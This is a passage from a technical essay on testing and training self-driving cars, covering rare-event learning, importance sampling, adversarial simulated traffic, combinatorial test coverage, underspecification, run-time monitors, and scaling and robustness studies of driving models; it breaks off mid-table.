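The argument concerns how a neural network learns. At each step of training, the network processes a batch of examples. Each example pushes each of its parameters up or down, and the training program moves the parameter by the average push. Suppose one example in a million shows a dangerous moment and pushes a parameter by one unit in the right direction, while each ordinary example pushes it by one unit up or down at random. In a batch of a million, the useful pushes add up to 1, but the random ones typically add up to about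 1,000 (the square root of a million) in one direction or the other, so the network learns almost nothing about danger from the batch.

Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If a fraction ρ of the examples are safety-critical and the pushes from the others cancel out on average, then the variance of the average push is at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the program ignored the ordinary examples. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger. They call this growth exponential only because they define rarity on a logarithmic scale. The proof also assumes that ordinary examples push as hard as dangerous ones, which they say is most plausible at the start of training, so the effect is probably weaker in a network that already handles ordinary driving well.

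The shortage of dangerous situations to learn from worsens as the cars improve, because a safer car gets into fewer of them. Standard methods for rebalancing data work when common examples outnumber rare ones by up to about 1,000 to 1, but Liu and Feng put the ratio for safety-critical perception at over a million to 1.

The obvious remedy is to train only on dangerous moments, if developers can identify them. In an earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warn that the network needs near misses in which the car did the right thing as well as crashes, and that developers should leave out uneventful driving, which may make up much of the recording before a crash.

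Liu and Feng are right that the shape of the tail doesn't affect their theorem. Dangerous moments are equally rare in the two imaginary worlds, so the learning signal is as weak in one as in the other. But the shape does determine whether drive/fail/fix works, which was Koopman's question. Mobileye, a developer of driving systems, thinks the shape matters for learning too. In *why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, it uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that extra data help less when the distribution of situations is heavy-tailed and several responses to each situation may be correct.

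### Importance sampling

The rarity of dangerous events makes testing harder, as well as training. A simulation that copies ordinary traffic will mostly produce uneventful driving, just as real roads do. Testers can avoid this with importance sampling, a statistical method that makes dangerous events far more common in the simulation than in reality and then corrects the results for the difference.

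Let p(x) be the real probability of a situation x, and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester runs n simulations with situations drawn from q, and estimates the crash rate as

(1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where c(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not. The ratio p/q is a weight that shrinks each crash in proportion to how much the tester exaggerated the situation that led to it.

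For example, suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per million encounters. A tester using ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to see 100 crashes. If the tester makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, 2,000 runs will produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/2,000, which is one per million. This estimate is about as precise as the one from ordinary simulation but takes one fifty-thousandth of the runs.

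Importance sampling has two weaknesses. First, q must be above zero for every situation that could really lead to a crash, because a situation that never occurs in the test adds nothing to the sum. Second, the method becomes unstable when testers change many probabilities at once, because each run's weight is then a product of many ratios and a few runs can dominate the total. For this reason, most early tests of this kind covered only a few seconds of driving with one or two other cars.

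### Teaching the traffic to be dangerous

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) describe a way to run longer tests by changing very little of how simulated traffic behaves. They used recordings of human drivers in Michigan to build realistic simulated highway traffic. Once per simulated second, their program scores each manoeuvre that each nearby car could make, multiplying how often people make that manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash with the car under test. If any nearby car could cause a crash, the program makes the car with the highest total score more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre. All the other cars drive normally.

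The program altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the test car, which kept the weights stable. Those changes were enough because most serious crashes involve few vehicles. In 2018, crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries on American roads.

Feng and colleagues tested two driving models. The first crashed once every 513,000 simulated miles, close to the human average of 479,000 on highways. Measuring this to the chosen precision took 43.9 million runs of 400 metres in ordinary simulation and 87,400 with the dangerous traffic, a reduction by a factor of about 500. The second model was about three times safer, and the number of runs fell by a factor of about 6,000. Importance sampling therefore helped more with the safer car, for which ordinary testing is slower.

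A later method, dense reinforcement learning, uses a neural network to control the surrounding traffic. Feng, Liu and others published it in *Nature* in 2023. The network learns by trial and error to create dangerous situations, and its developers address the curse of rarity by deleting uneventful stretches from its training data. They tested the method with real cars surrounded by virtual vehicles on two Michigan test tracks. Mcity, the University of Michigan research partnership that Liu directs, reported in *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) that the method reduces the miles required by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although the headline gives a factor of one thousand. At the higher figure, 27,500 miles on a test track could replace 275 million miles on the road.

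Such methods partly address Koopman's complaint, in his 2018 slides, that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". In one crash from the 2021 experiments, the test car swerved left to avoid a car cutting in, just as that car moved back to the left. The program found this sequence among ordinary manoeuvres, without an engineer having to think of it. Koopman believes that many edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things.

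The methods are less good at finding hazards that are missing from the data. Feng and colleagues took the probability of each manoeuvre from how often it occurred in their recordings, so a manoeuvre that no recorded driver made had a probability of zero, and the first weakness of importance sampling applied. Their recordings covered highway driving in daylight on dry roads, and the 2021 tests did not examine perception. They proved that their method is unbiased, and it gave the same crash rates as the slower simulation, but this shows only that the two simulations agree. In the earlier example, if drivers on real roads cut in three times as often as those in the recordings, both simulations will give a third of the true crash rate.

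### Generated driving worlds

Generative models can produce scenes that no test car has recorded. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different route. They can also convert dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant.

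Other developers use generative models to look for more ordinary dangers. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a system that computes a risk score for every frame of a drive and uses the scores to generate risky scenes. In one example, two cars turn left side by side, and a slight difference in timing could cause a sideswipe. This work probably matters more for safety than simulating elephants, because a person writing test cases by hand could easily overlook such a scene.

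These worlds draw on knowledge from beyond Waymo's own fleet, so they can contain hazards that its cars have never encountered, which is an advantage over the recordings from Michigan. But a generated tornado can show only how the car would behave in a tornado, not how often tornadoes occur, so it doesn't provide the p(x) that importance sampling needs. Waymo also gives no measurements of how closely its generated sensor data match real data. It says that events like these are almost impossible to capture at scale in reality, so there are few real recordings to check the generated data against.

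Developers often have to choose between realism and novelty. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, found that methods that start from recorded driving produce realistic scenarios, while those that search for crashes or combine elements produce artificial ones. Reconstructing a recording only reproduces a known scenario, but engineers can vary its details to create new ones. Koopman expects generated training data to help with some combinations but not to be enough, because the models that generate it are themselves statistical.

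### How much of the tail simulation can reach

In the second imaginary world, a simulator can faithfully generate 80% of the 10,000 types of hazard, and engineers use it to find and fix all of those. They can find the other 2,000 types only when cars meet them on the road. After 270 million miles, 76% of those remain, and the hazard rate is 15% of what it was originally. The cars now meet a hazard they can't handle every 655,000 miles, one-fifth as often as they would without the simulator.

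That is a large gain, and it makes the simplest version of drive/fail/fix look unfairly slow. But the 10,000-fold speed-up applies only to hazards that the simulator can generate, so once the engineers have fixed the 80%, running the same simulator for longer achieves nothing. Halving what remains would take almost 700 million more miles on the road, or a simulator that can generate a wider range of hazards.

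Simulation helps less when it is inaccurate. If the simulated version of a hazard is easier than the real one, engineers will consider the hazard solved while the cars still fail at it. If it is harder, they may train the cars to brake for dangers that don't exist. Liu and Feng similarly point out that inaccurate simulated drivers can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Data that would show how heavy the tail is

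A company could learn a good deal about the tail by counting how many new types of hazard its cars meet as they drive. The expected numbers differ sharply between the imaginary worlds:

| Stretch of driving | 100 types | 10,000 types | Mixture of common and rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 million miles | 63 new types | 100 | 81 |
| Second 10 million | 23 | 99 | 61 |
| Tenth 10 million | 0 | 91 | 45 |
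| Twenty-seventh 10 million | 0 | 77 | 38 |

By the end of the second row, the company would know which of the two worlds it was in. Waymo reported in February 2026 that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles, so it should already have enough driving to draw the curve for hazards this common.

The count would have to include hazards that the cars now handle, because each type disappears from a record of failures once engineers have fixed it. The company would also need to choose its list of types in advance, record how severe each event could have been, and keep separate counts for each city and software version. Requests for remote assistance would be a convenient starting point, though they omit errors the software made with high confidence.

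Regulators and outside researchers would need these counts too. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 already requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Assessors also need to know whether a scenario and the condition that triggers a failure tend to occur together. For example, school buses run early in the morning, when the sun is low, so multiplying their separate frequencies would underestimate how often a car meets both.

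Two measurements would help settle the disagreement over simulation. After each fix, engineers could test the car on similar hazards kept out of its training, to see how many types of hazard one fix removes. They could also check whether the simulator had already produced each new type of hazard that the fleet meets on the road. The share it had already produced is the figure assumed above to be 80%, and publishing it would give outsiders a much better idea of how useful a company's simulated miles are.

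## Why test coverage falls behind as systems grow more complex

A simulator can run far more situations than a test fleet will meet, but engineers still have to choose which ones to run. Suppose they describe a road scene by 20 conditions, such as rain, light, road surface and the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and allow each condition five values. That gives 5^20 different scenes, or about 95 trillion. At a minute of simulation each, one computer would need about 181 million years to run them all.

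Test coverage is the share of relevant situations, or combinations of conditions, that testing has exercised. If a self-driving car could face about 100 trillion different scenes, a company that simulated a billion of them would have covered 0.001%. But most of those scenes would differ only in ways that don't affect the car, so a tester who knew which differences mattered could skip nearly all of them.

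### Testing pairs and triples

Combinatorial testing, or t-way testing, relies on the observation that few failures depend on every condition at once. Suppose the tests vary 20 conditions, and a car misses a school bus's flashing lights only when there is fog and the sun is low. Any test of that scene with fog and a low sun will reveal the fault, whatever the other 18 conditions are. The tester therefore looks for a small set of scenes, called a covering array, in which every combination of values for any t conditions appears at least once.

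Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations to cover. Each scene covers 190 of them, so at least 25 scenes are needed, and a few dozen are enough in practice.

| Conditions combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Theoretical minimum number of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 |
| 4 | 3.0 million | 625 |
| 6 | 606 million | 15,625 |
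| All 20 | 95 trillion | 95 trillion |

According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t conditions grows in proportion to v^t × log n, where n is the total number of conditions and v is the number of values each can take. Doubling the conditions from 20 to 40 therefore requires only about 23% more tests, although it squares the number of possible scenes.

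The case for testing only combinations of a few factors is empirical. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide for NIST, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) report that a single value triggered 67% of the failures in a NASA database system, while combinations of at most two values accounted for 93% and at most three for 98%. Medical devices, a web browser and a server showed a similar pattern, and NIST has never seen a failure that needed more than six factors. They argue that if no failure needs more than t factors, testing every t-way combination is in some sense equivalent to testing everything. Testing pairs alone may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

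This guarantee has conditions that are harder to meet on a road than in a database. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that a fault may depend on more than t factors. Testers also have to divide continuous quantities, such as distance, into a few classes. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a common procedure in which testers first choose combinations of classes, then draw exact values at random within each class. A car that fails only when a pedestrian is between 31 and 33 metres away could pass every test. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) calls the assumption that scenes in the same class are interchangeable a "believed equivalence".

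The guarantee also assumes that a car which fails in some combination of conditions fails there every time. Intermittent faults take many more tests to find. Suppose fog and a low sun together make the car fail to detect the bus in 10% of encounters. One test of that pair has a 90% chance of missing the fault. A tester who wants a 95% chance of finding it must test the pair 29 times, and doing this for every pair takes at least 725 scenes.

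Finally, testers need to know what a correct result looks like, and avoiding a collision isn't enough. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two cars approaching a merge point at the same constant speed. They collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same moment. If one starts more than 10 metres further from it than the other, they will miss each other even if the car under test ignores the other car. The test counts towards coverage, but testers learn nothing from it about how the car drives. Counts of failures can mislead too. Li and colleagues cite a set of 330 generated scenarios that produced 52 accidents, of which only four were distinct and the other 48 repeated them with irrelevant objects added.

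### When the order of events matters

An ordinary covering array covers combinations of conditions but not the order of events. A car that stops for a school bus will pass a test that ends when the car comes to rest, even if it would drive off ten seconds later with the bus's stop arm still out.

Kuhn and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the sequence-covering array, which is a set of tests that includes every possible ordering of any t events. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but 14 tests cover every ordering of any three of them, and 72 cover every ordering of any four. Two tests are always enough to cover pairs, because the second can reverse the order of the first. Testers used the method on a laptop system with eight setup steps, which have 40,320 possible orders, and ended up with 19 tests.

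In these arrays each event happens once per test, which works for testing the order in which equipment is plugged in. But events on a street can repeat, as when a pedestrian steps off the kerb, steps back, and steps off again. If one of ten events can happen each second, 20 seconds of driving has 10^20 possible sequences, about a million times the number of scenes in the original example. Timing also matters, since a cyclist who arrives half a second later may pose no danger. In slides for a US nuclear regulator's workshop, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak argue that any measure of whether testing is adequate must cover both combinations and sequences of inputs.

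A car's behaviour also depends on what its software has already computed. In the fault behind Waymo's school bus recall, a waiting car moved off because its software had classified the car as being in the way. A test plan that listed only road conditions would not have included that software state.

### Interactions inside the car

A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could interact, so 10 components have 45 possible pairwise interactions and 100 have 4,950. These are upper limits, because engineers try to isolate most components from each other. If each of 100 modules passes data only to the next one, there are 99 connections. But two modules that exchange no data can still affect each other through a shared computer, power supply or map.

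In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used two properties to explain why some systems have accidents that nobody foresaw. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling when its processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, and a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought accidents in such systems were inevitable, or "normal".

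A robotaxi is a complex system whose coupling changes as it drives. At 30 miles per hour it travels 13 metres every second, which leaves no time for outside help. Once it has stopped in a quiet street, a remote assistant can take a minute to look around. Perrow's theory helps explain why developers rely so heavily on stopping the car, but it can't predict how often a car will crash. The theory has no scale for complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call a system complex after an accident.

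Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers who tested 27 versions of the same program, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can happen when no component has broken. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Most probably, its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a touchdown, and it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The software met its written requirements, but these didn't mention the false signal, even though engineers knew the legs could produce one.

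Testing each part of the lander against its own requirements could have reached 100% coverage and still missed this fault. Leveson therefore recommends starting from constraints on the whole system, such as "the engines must not stop before landing", and asking how the parts could together violate them. The Waymo recall fits this account quite well. Moving out of the way of a bus and predicting what other road users intend are both sensible features, but a change to the prediction method made the combination dangerous.

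### Assumptions made at design time

The lander's engineers had made a design-time assumption, meaning they took something to be true and the craft's safety depended on it. Jenihhin and colleagues list heavy reliance on such assumptions as a defining feature of autonomous systems, because these systems operate in changeable, uncertain surroundings. In driverless cars, these assumptions enter through the requirements, the operational design domain and the list of scenarios to test.

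*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) says that designers can't write down an operational design domain completely. Anything physically possible can happen on a road, so any division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts will be wrong somewhere. For instance, designers might leave pedestrians and cyclists out of a motorway specification because the law bans them there, but they can still appear. Designers still need such a division, because without one the specification would never end.

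Testers make similar assumptions. In the framework that Li and colleagues use, normal conditions exclude temporary road works, and all other road users obey the traffic rules. These assumptions are reasonable for finding failures that are clearly the software's fault, because a bad enough driver can make almost any other car crash. But testers could cover every situation that meets these conditions and never test how the car responds to a road worker holding a stop sign.

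ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, addresses this problem by dividing scenarios into four groups:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers confirm that the car handles them | Developers change the car or restrict where it drives |
| **Unknown** | No harm results, but nobody can count them as evidence | Developers search for them until the remaining risk is acceptable |

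A coverage percentage normally counts only known scenarios. If a developer has tested 900 of 1,000 known scenarios, its coverage is 90%. If there are another 10,000 scenarios the developer hasn't thought of, the true figure is about 8%. A list of completed tests doesn't show how much of the risk is still unseen, though statistical methods can estimate it.

An update can also make a system unsafe in a scenario it was known to handle safely, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with stopped school buses. The developer won't find out until someone repeats the test.

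### Learned components have no specification

Engineers can measure how much of a conventional program their tests have exercised. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires this for software whose failure could destroy an airliner, using a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, each condition in each decision must take every possible value during testing, and testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program brakes when "an object is ahead and the gap is closing", testers must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the program brakes.

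A neural network has few such decisions in its code. A typical image network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows, so a single photograph can exercise every line of code. The network stores what it has learned in its numerical parameters. Testers can instead count how many of its artificial neurons they have activated, but activating a neuron does not necessarily test a dangerous situation.

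There is also no full specification to test a perception network against. Engineers can specify that a braking controller must stop the car before it reaches an obstacle at a given distance, but they can't write a rule that picks out every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, so they give the network labelled examples and measure how often it labels new ones correctly. In *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers, consulted practitioners from several industries, and concluded that code review and tests of individual components are inadequate for such systems because so much of their behaviour comes from data.

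A high score on the examples leaves much of the network's behaviour undetermined. Suppose that in every training picture, a stopped school bus has both its lights flashing (L = 1) and its stop arm out (A = 1), and that all other buses have neither. A simple model computes the score

w₁L + w₂A

and stops the car if the score is above one half. Any positive weights that add up to 1 give a perfect result on these pictures. One model may learn w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1, and another the reverse. If fog hides the lights, only the second model will stop. If the arm is broken, only the first will. An ordinary test set can't tell them apart, because in its pictures the two signals always occur together.

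D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in their 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on test data resembling the training data. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones. The group found similar differences in medical models, including an eye disease model tested on images from a type of camera missing from its training data.

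The researchers recommended stress tests for each property that matters in use. In the school bus example, developers would test the model on buses with only one of the two signals. Stress tests work well for dependencies that developers think of. But because each round of training can produce a different solution, a model may pass a stress test that its successor fails, even if their average scores are identical.

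### The argument that no meaningful measure exists

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that autonomous vehicles have no meaningful coverage criteria. No measure shows how much of the relevant behaviour testers have explored, or lets them gain confidence in proportion to the number and variety of their tests, he argues. Testers must cover many road layouts and, for each layout, many arrangements of moving vehicles, speeds and weather. Counting simulated miles doesn't help unless the developer can show which situations those miles included.

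Engineers often work around limited test coverage by testing the hardest cases. Suppose a car needs three seconds to reach a merge point, and the speed limit on the main road is 15 metres per second. The car can go first if the nearest approaching vehicle is at least 45 metres (3 × 15) from the merge point, provided there is also room to brake behind any vehicle ahead. A car that merges safely with a gap of 45 metres should also manage 60 or 80, so one test could replace many.

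Li and colleagues checked whether this inference holds for eight openly available driving systems in simulation, four modular and four end-to-end. All four end-to-end systems sometimes passed a hard test but had a safety failure in an easier version. These cases made up 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the types of scenario where they occurred. Only one modular system, Apollo, had such failures, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. LMDrive, an end-to-end system, also changed its behaviour for no good reason. It merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but when the researchers added a second car behind that one, at 45 metres, it waited for both to pass.

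These results undermine worst-case testing, but they are weaker evidence that modular designs are safer. All eight systems failed in some cases close to the limit of what was physically possible, where the car had to choose whether to wait or go. At junctions with yield signs, one modular system failed this way in 61% of tests and one end-to-end system in 71.5%. Li and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so these are not failure rates for ordinary driving. None of the eight systems is the software Waymo uses to carry passengers.

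The inference also appears in recent proposals for testing. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses covering arrays of pairs and triples to find a minimum set of scenarios, and advises testers to respect rules such as "a slippery road is at least as demanding as one with more grip." This rule is true of the road itself, but the driving software may still do worse on the road with more grip.

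NIST's researchers agree with much of Sifakis's diagnosis but not with the conclusion. *NIST's Autonomous Systems Assurance* accepts that conventional coverage measures are inadequate for self-driving cars, and proposes measuring how well tests cover combinations of inputs. This may be the only way to judge whether testing an autonomous system has been adequate, NIST says. Other researchers have built such measures. *WM-Cov* (2026) sorts simulated drives by six features, including the type of interaction, the level of risk and how the car behaved, and combines two kinds of coverage:

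Coverage = α × (weighted average coverage of single features) + (1 − α) × (coverage of selected pairs)

If a set of tests includes every category of each feature but only 60% of the selected pairs, its coverage is 80% when α, the weight given to individual categories, is 0.5 and 96% when α is 0.9. The formula does not link coverage to the chance of a crash. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same gap in combinatorial methods, which had no systematic way to determine what coverage would be meaningful.

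Sifakis is right that no such score can certify a car, and even high coverage is only weak evidence of safety. But the scores are useful for finding omissions, and low coverage is good evidence of inadequate testing. If a developer has never tested a car near a school bus in fog, an assessor can object without knowing how likely a failure is.

### Designs that need fewer tests

Test coverage can keep up with complexity if engineers choose designs that need less testing. An end-to-end system, for example, has no hand-built interfaces between modules. The Mars Polar Lander's fault lay in such an interface, because one team's description of the legs omitted information that another team's software needed. A single network also has no pairwise interactions between components if the whole network is counted as one component.

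The count is therefore a poor measure of complexity. In an end-to-end system, the interactions are among the network's parameters, where engineers find them harder to examine. Sifakis sees growing interest in returning to modular designs for this reason. Still, removing a badly designed interface is a gain, and experiments are needed to determine whether the network handles new situations better.

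Redundancy is a clearer example of added parts lowering risk. Suppose a car's cameras miss one pedestrian in 1,000, its lidar also misses one in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects somebody. If the misses are independent, the car misses one pedestrian in a million. If instead the lidar misses a tenth of the pedestrians that the cameras miss, the car misses one in 10,000, still ten times better than with cameras alone. The car has more components and more possible interactions, but it is safer, though it may brake for more false alarms.

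The benefit depends on how the car combines its sources. Saidi (2023) warns in *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems* that when vehicles at a junction share what they see, a majority vote can make them less reliable if some have a poor view. For example, if one car is right 99% of the time about whether a pedestrian is crossing, two others are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right only 95.7% of the time, so the group would do better to trust the first car.

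Engineers can also divide the driving task so that tests of small parts support a conclusion about the whole. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) reduces driving to three situations: following a road, merging, and crossing a junction. A route with 100 such situations has 3^100 possible sequences, far too many to test. The paper cites a proof that if a car drives safely and legally in each situation it meets, it does so along the whole route. Testers then need to examine only the three situations, with the relevant arrangements of nearby vehicles.

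The proof assumes that other road users obey the rules and that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. It also doesn't guarantee that the car will pass the tests. Four open modular systems had accidents in the 2024 tests, mainly because the software overestimated the car's ability to get across in time. But the proof identifies which tests matter, which is a great improvement on simulating random traffic.

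A run-time monitor checks the car as it drives and overrides the main software if a safety condition is about to fail. A simple monitor for stationary obstacles might require

v²/(2b) + vτ ≤ d

where v is the car's speed, b its braking deceleration, τ the delay before the brakes act, and d the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. At 15 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the car needs 26 metres to stop. If the monitor always brakes in time to keep this condition true, the car can't hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the main software does. The argument is the same for a network with a thousand parameters or a billion.

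Testers then have to check the monitor's assumptions instead of the whole driving system. If only four of the 20 conditions affect braking, there are 625 combinations, and testers could cover them all on a test track. But on a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 45 metres to stop, so a monitor that assumes a dry road would brake 19 metres too late. The monitor also depends on the distance d, which comes from sensors and perception software that all 20 conditions may affect. A monitor can make the planning software's complexity almost irrelevant to this hazard, but it can't compensate when the sensors and perception software miss an obstacle.

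### When complexity widens the gap

Adding a twenty-first condition multiplies the number of possible scenes by five, but it raises the number of pairs by only 11%, to 5,250. Whether testers can keep up with added complexity therefore depends mainly on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. NIST's evidence that six are enough comes from conventional software. A neural network may follow the same rule if its failures depend on things that people can name, such as fog or a low sun, but no short list of conditions will capture failures that depend on fine details of the image.

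Developers could investigate this by replaying each known failure in simulation, returning one condition at a time to an ordinary value, and counting how many conditions are necessary for the failure. If the answer is usually two or three, covering arrays will find most similar faults with a modest number of tests, provided that testers repeat each test often enough to catch intermittent faults.

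A new component widens the gap when it makes safe behaviour depend on something that didn't matter before. It can narrow the gap when it limits what the rest of the system can do and engineers can test it separately, or when it fails independently of the part it backs up. Restricting the operational design domain can also narrow the gap, as long as the car can recognise when it has left that domain. If an operator cuts each of the 20 conditions from five values to three, the number of scenes falls from 95 trillion to 3.5 billion.

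A single car can contain both components that restrict its behavior and components that add to it. A checker that can only reject dangerous trajectories reduces the ways the car can cause harm. Waymo's feature for clearing a path for buses added a new situation in which its cars would move, so every situation in which a car was supposed to remain stopped needed retesting.

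## Experiments on whether larger driving models are also more robust

Tesla and Wayve expect driving models trained on more data with more computing power to cope better with unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. If they are right, developers can partly make up for incomplete testing by building a better model. There is a good case for this view. In image recognition, networks that did better on ordinary pictures usually also did better on unusual ones. Waymo has found that its motion models improve predictably as it trains larger ones on more data. Handling unfamiliar objects also takes general knowledge, such as how a fallen tree differs from a plastic bag, which a large model is more likely to have.

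### Two findings from image recognition

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, on photographs with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. Accuracy on uncorrupted images had risen greatly between AlexNet (2012) and ResNet (2015), but relative robustness, which depends on how much a network's error rises on corrupted images, had hardly changed. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate in general.

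Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported more encouraging results in *Accuracy on the Line*, where models that were more accurate on data similar to their training data were usually also more accurate on different data. They tested many models on pairs of such datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. When they plotted accuracy on one dataset against accuracy on the other, the points fell close to a line, whatever the model's design, training set size or length of training. The exceptions included some artificially corrupted images and a set of tissue slides. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on the similar data do worse on the different data.

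The two findings are compatible, because a network can move up the line without doing any better under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Effective robustness measures whether it does better than that:

effective robustness = A − β(x)

Here x is the network's ordinary accuracy, A is its accuracy under shift, and β(x) is the accuracy under shift predicted by the line. Suppose the line predicts 72% for networks with 90% ordinary accuracy and 78% for those with 95%. A network that scores 90% ordinarily and 77% under shift has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points. One that scores 95% and 78% has none, although it is more accurate on both datasets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which introduced the measure, warns that a change to a network can raise its effective robustness without being useful, for instance by lowering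 its ordinary accuracy. A useful change should also raise accuracy under shift, and few of the 204 models in the study came from changes that did both.

People who say that larger models are more robust may mean that performance under shift improves, that the gap between performance in ordinary conditions and under shift narrows, or that the worst failures become acceptably rare. None of these guarantees the others. If a model improves from 80% to 90% in ordinary conditions and from 60% to 65% under shift, the gap grows from 20 points to 25. Tesla and Wayve don't need the gap to narrow at every step, as long as performance under shift keeps rising until even the worst failures are rare enough.

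### Waymo's scaling laws

In the Waymo technical report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how driving models improve with scale. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of recorded driving by human safety drivers. Each model receives the road layout, the traffic lights and five seconds of movement by nearby road users, and predicts how eight of them will move over the next 11 seconds.

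The training loss falls as a model assigns higher probability to what the road users really did. The lowest loss that the researchers could reach with an amount of computation C closely followed the formula

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation they used. With ten times the computation, the best choice is a model about 4.3 times larger and about 2.8 times as many training examples. The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, which is convenient for a car that has to react quickly.

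Those predictions were open-loop, meaning the researchers compared them with a recording the model could not influence. A model can do well at this and still drive badly, because small errors in its own driving can lead it into situations no recorded driver was in. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore also ran closed-loop tests, in which the model's actions change what happens next. The model drove for 30 simulated seconds and chose a new action ten times a second, while some of the simulated road users reacted to it. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training computation increased, along a curve of the same form.

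The study by Baniodeh and colleagues is the best evidence for the capability view, since several earlier studies had found that better open-loop scores did not lead to better driving. But it covers only a little over a hundredfold range of computation, which they consider too narrow to establish a scaling law for driving performance. The failure count also combines collisions with overcautious driving, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions. The fitted curve levels off above zero failures, possibly because the data were limited and repetitive or because the models received only basic information about each scene.

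The experiment also did not test distribution shift. The models received processed data on road users instead of camera images, so the experiment couldn't show how fog or a dirty lens would affect them.

### Bad weather and damaged images

Other researchers have tested shift directly, mostly on vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models extended to output a driving plan. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared six families of these models on 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, a collection of real recordings. NAVSIM scores each four-second plan from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort and safety, and a plan that leaves the road or causes a collision usually gets zero. The researchers then blurred, darkened or compressed the same images, or added noise to them.

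| Model | Clean images | Average over five corruptions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoRD, before reinforcement learning | 76.57 | 75.88 | 0.69 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 83.92 | 5.56 |
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | 90.71 | 88.76 | 1.95 |
| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | 90.91 | 89.93 | 0.98 |
| DriveBase+, 8 billion parameters | 91.27 | 90.78 | 0.49 |

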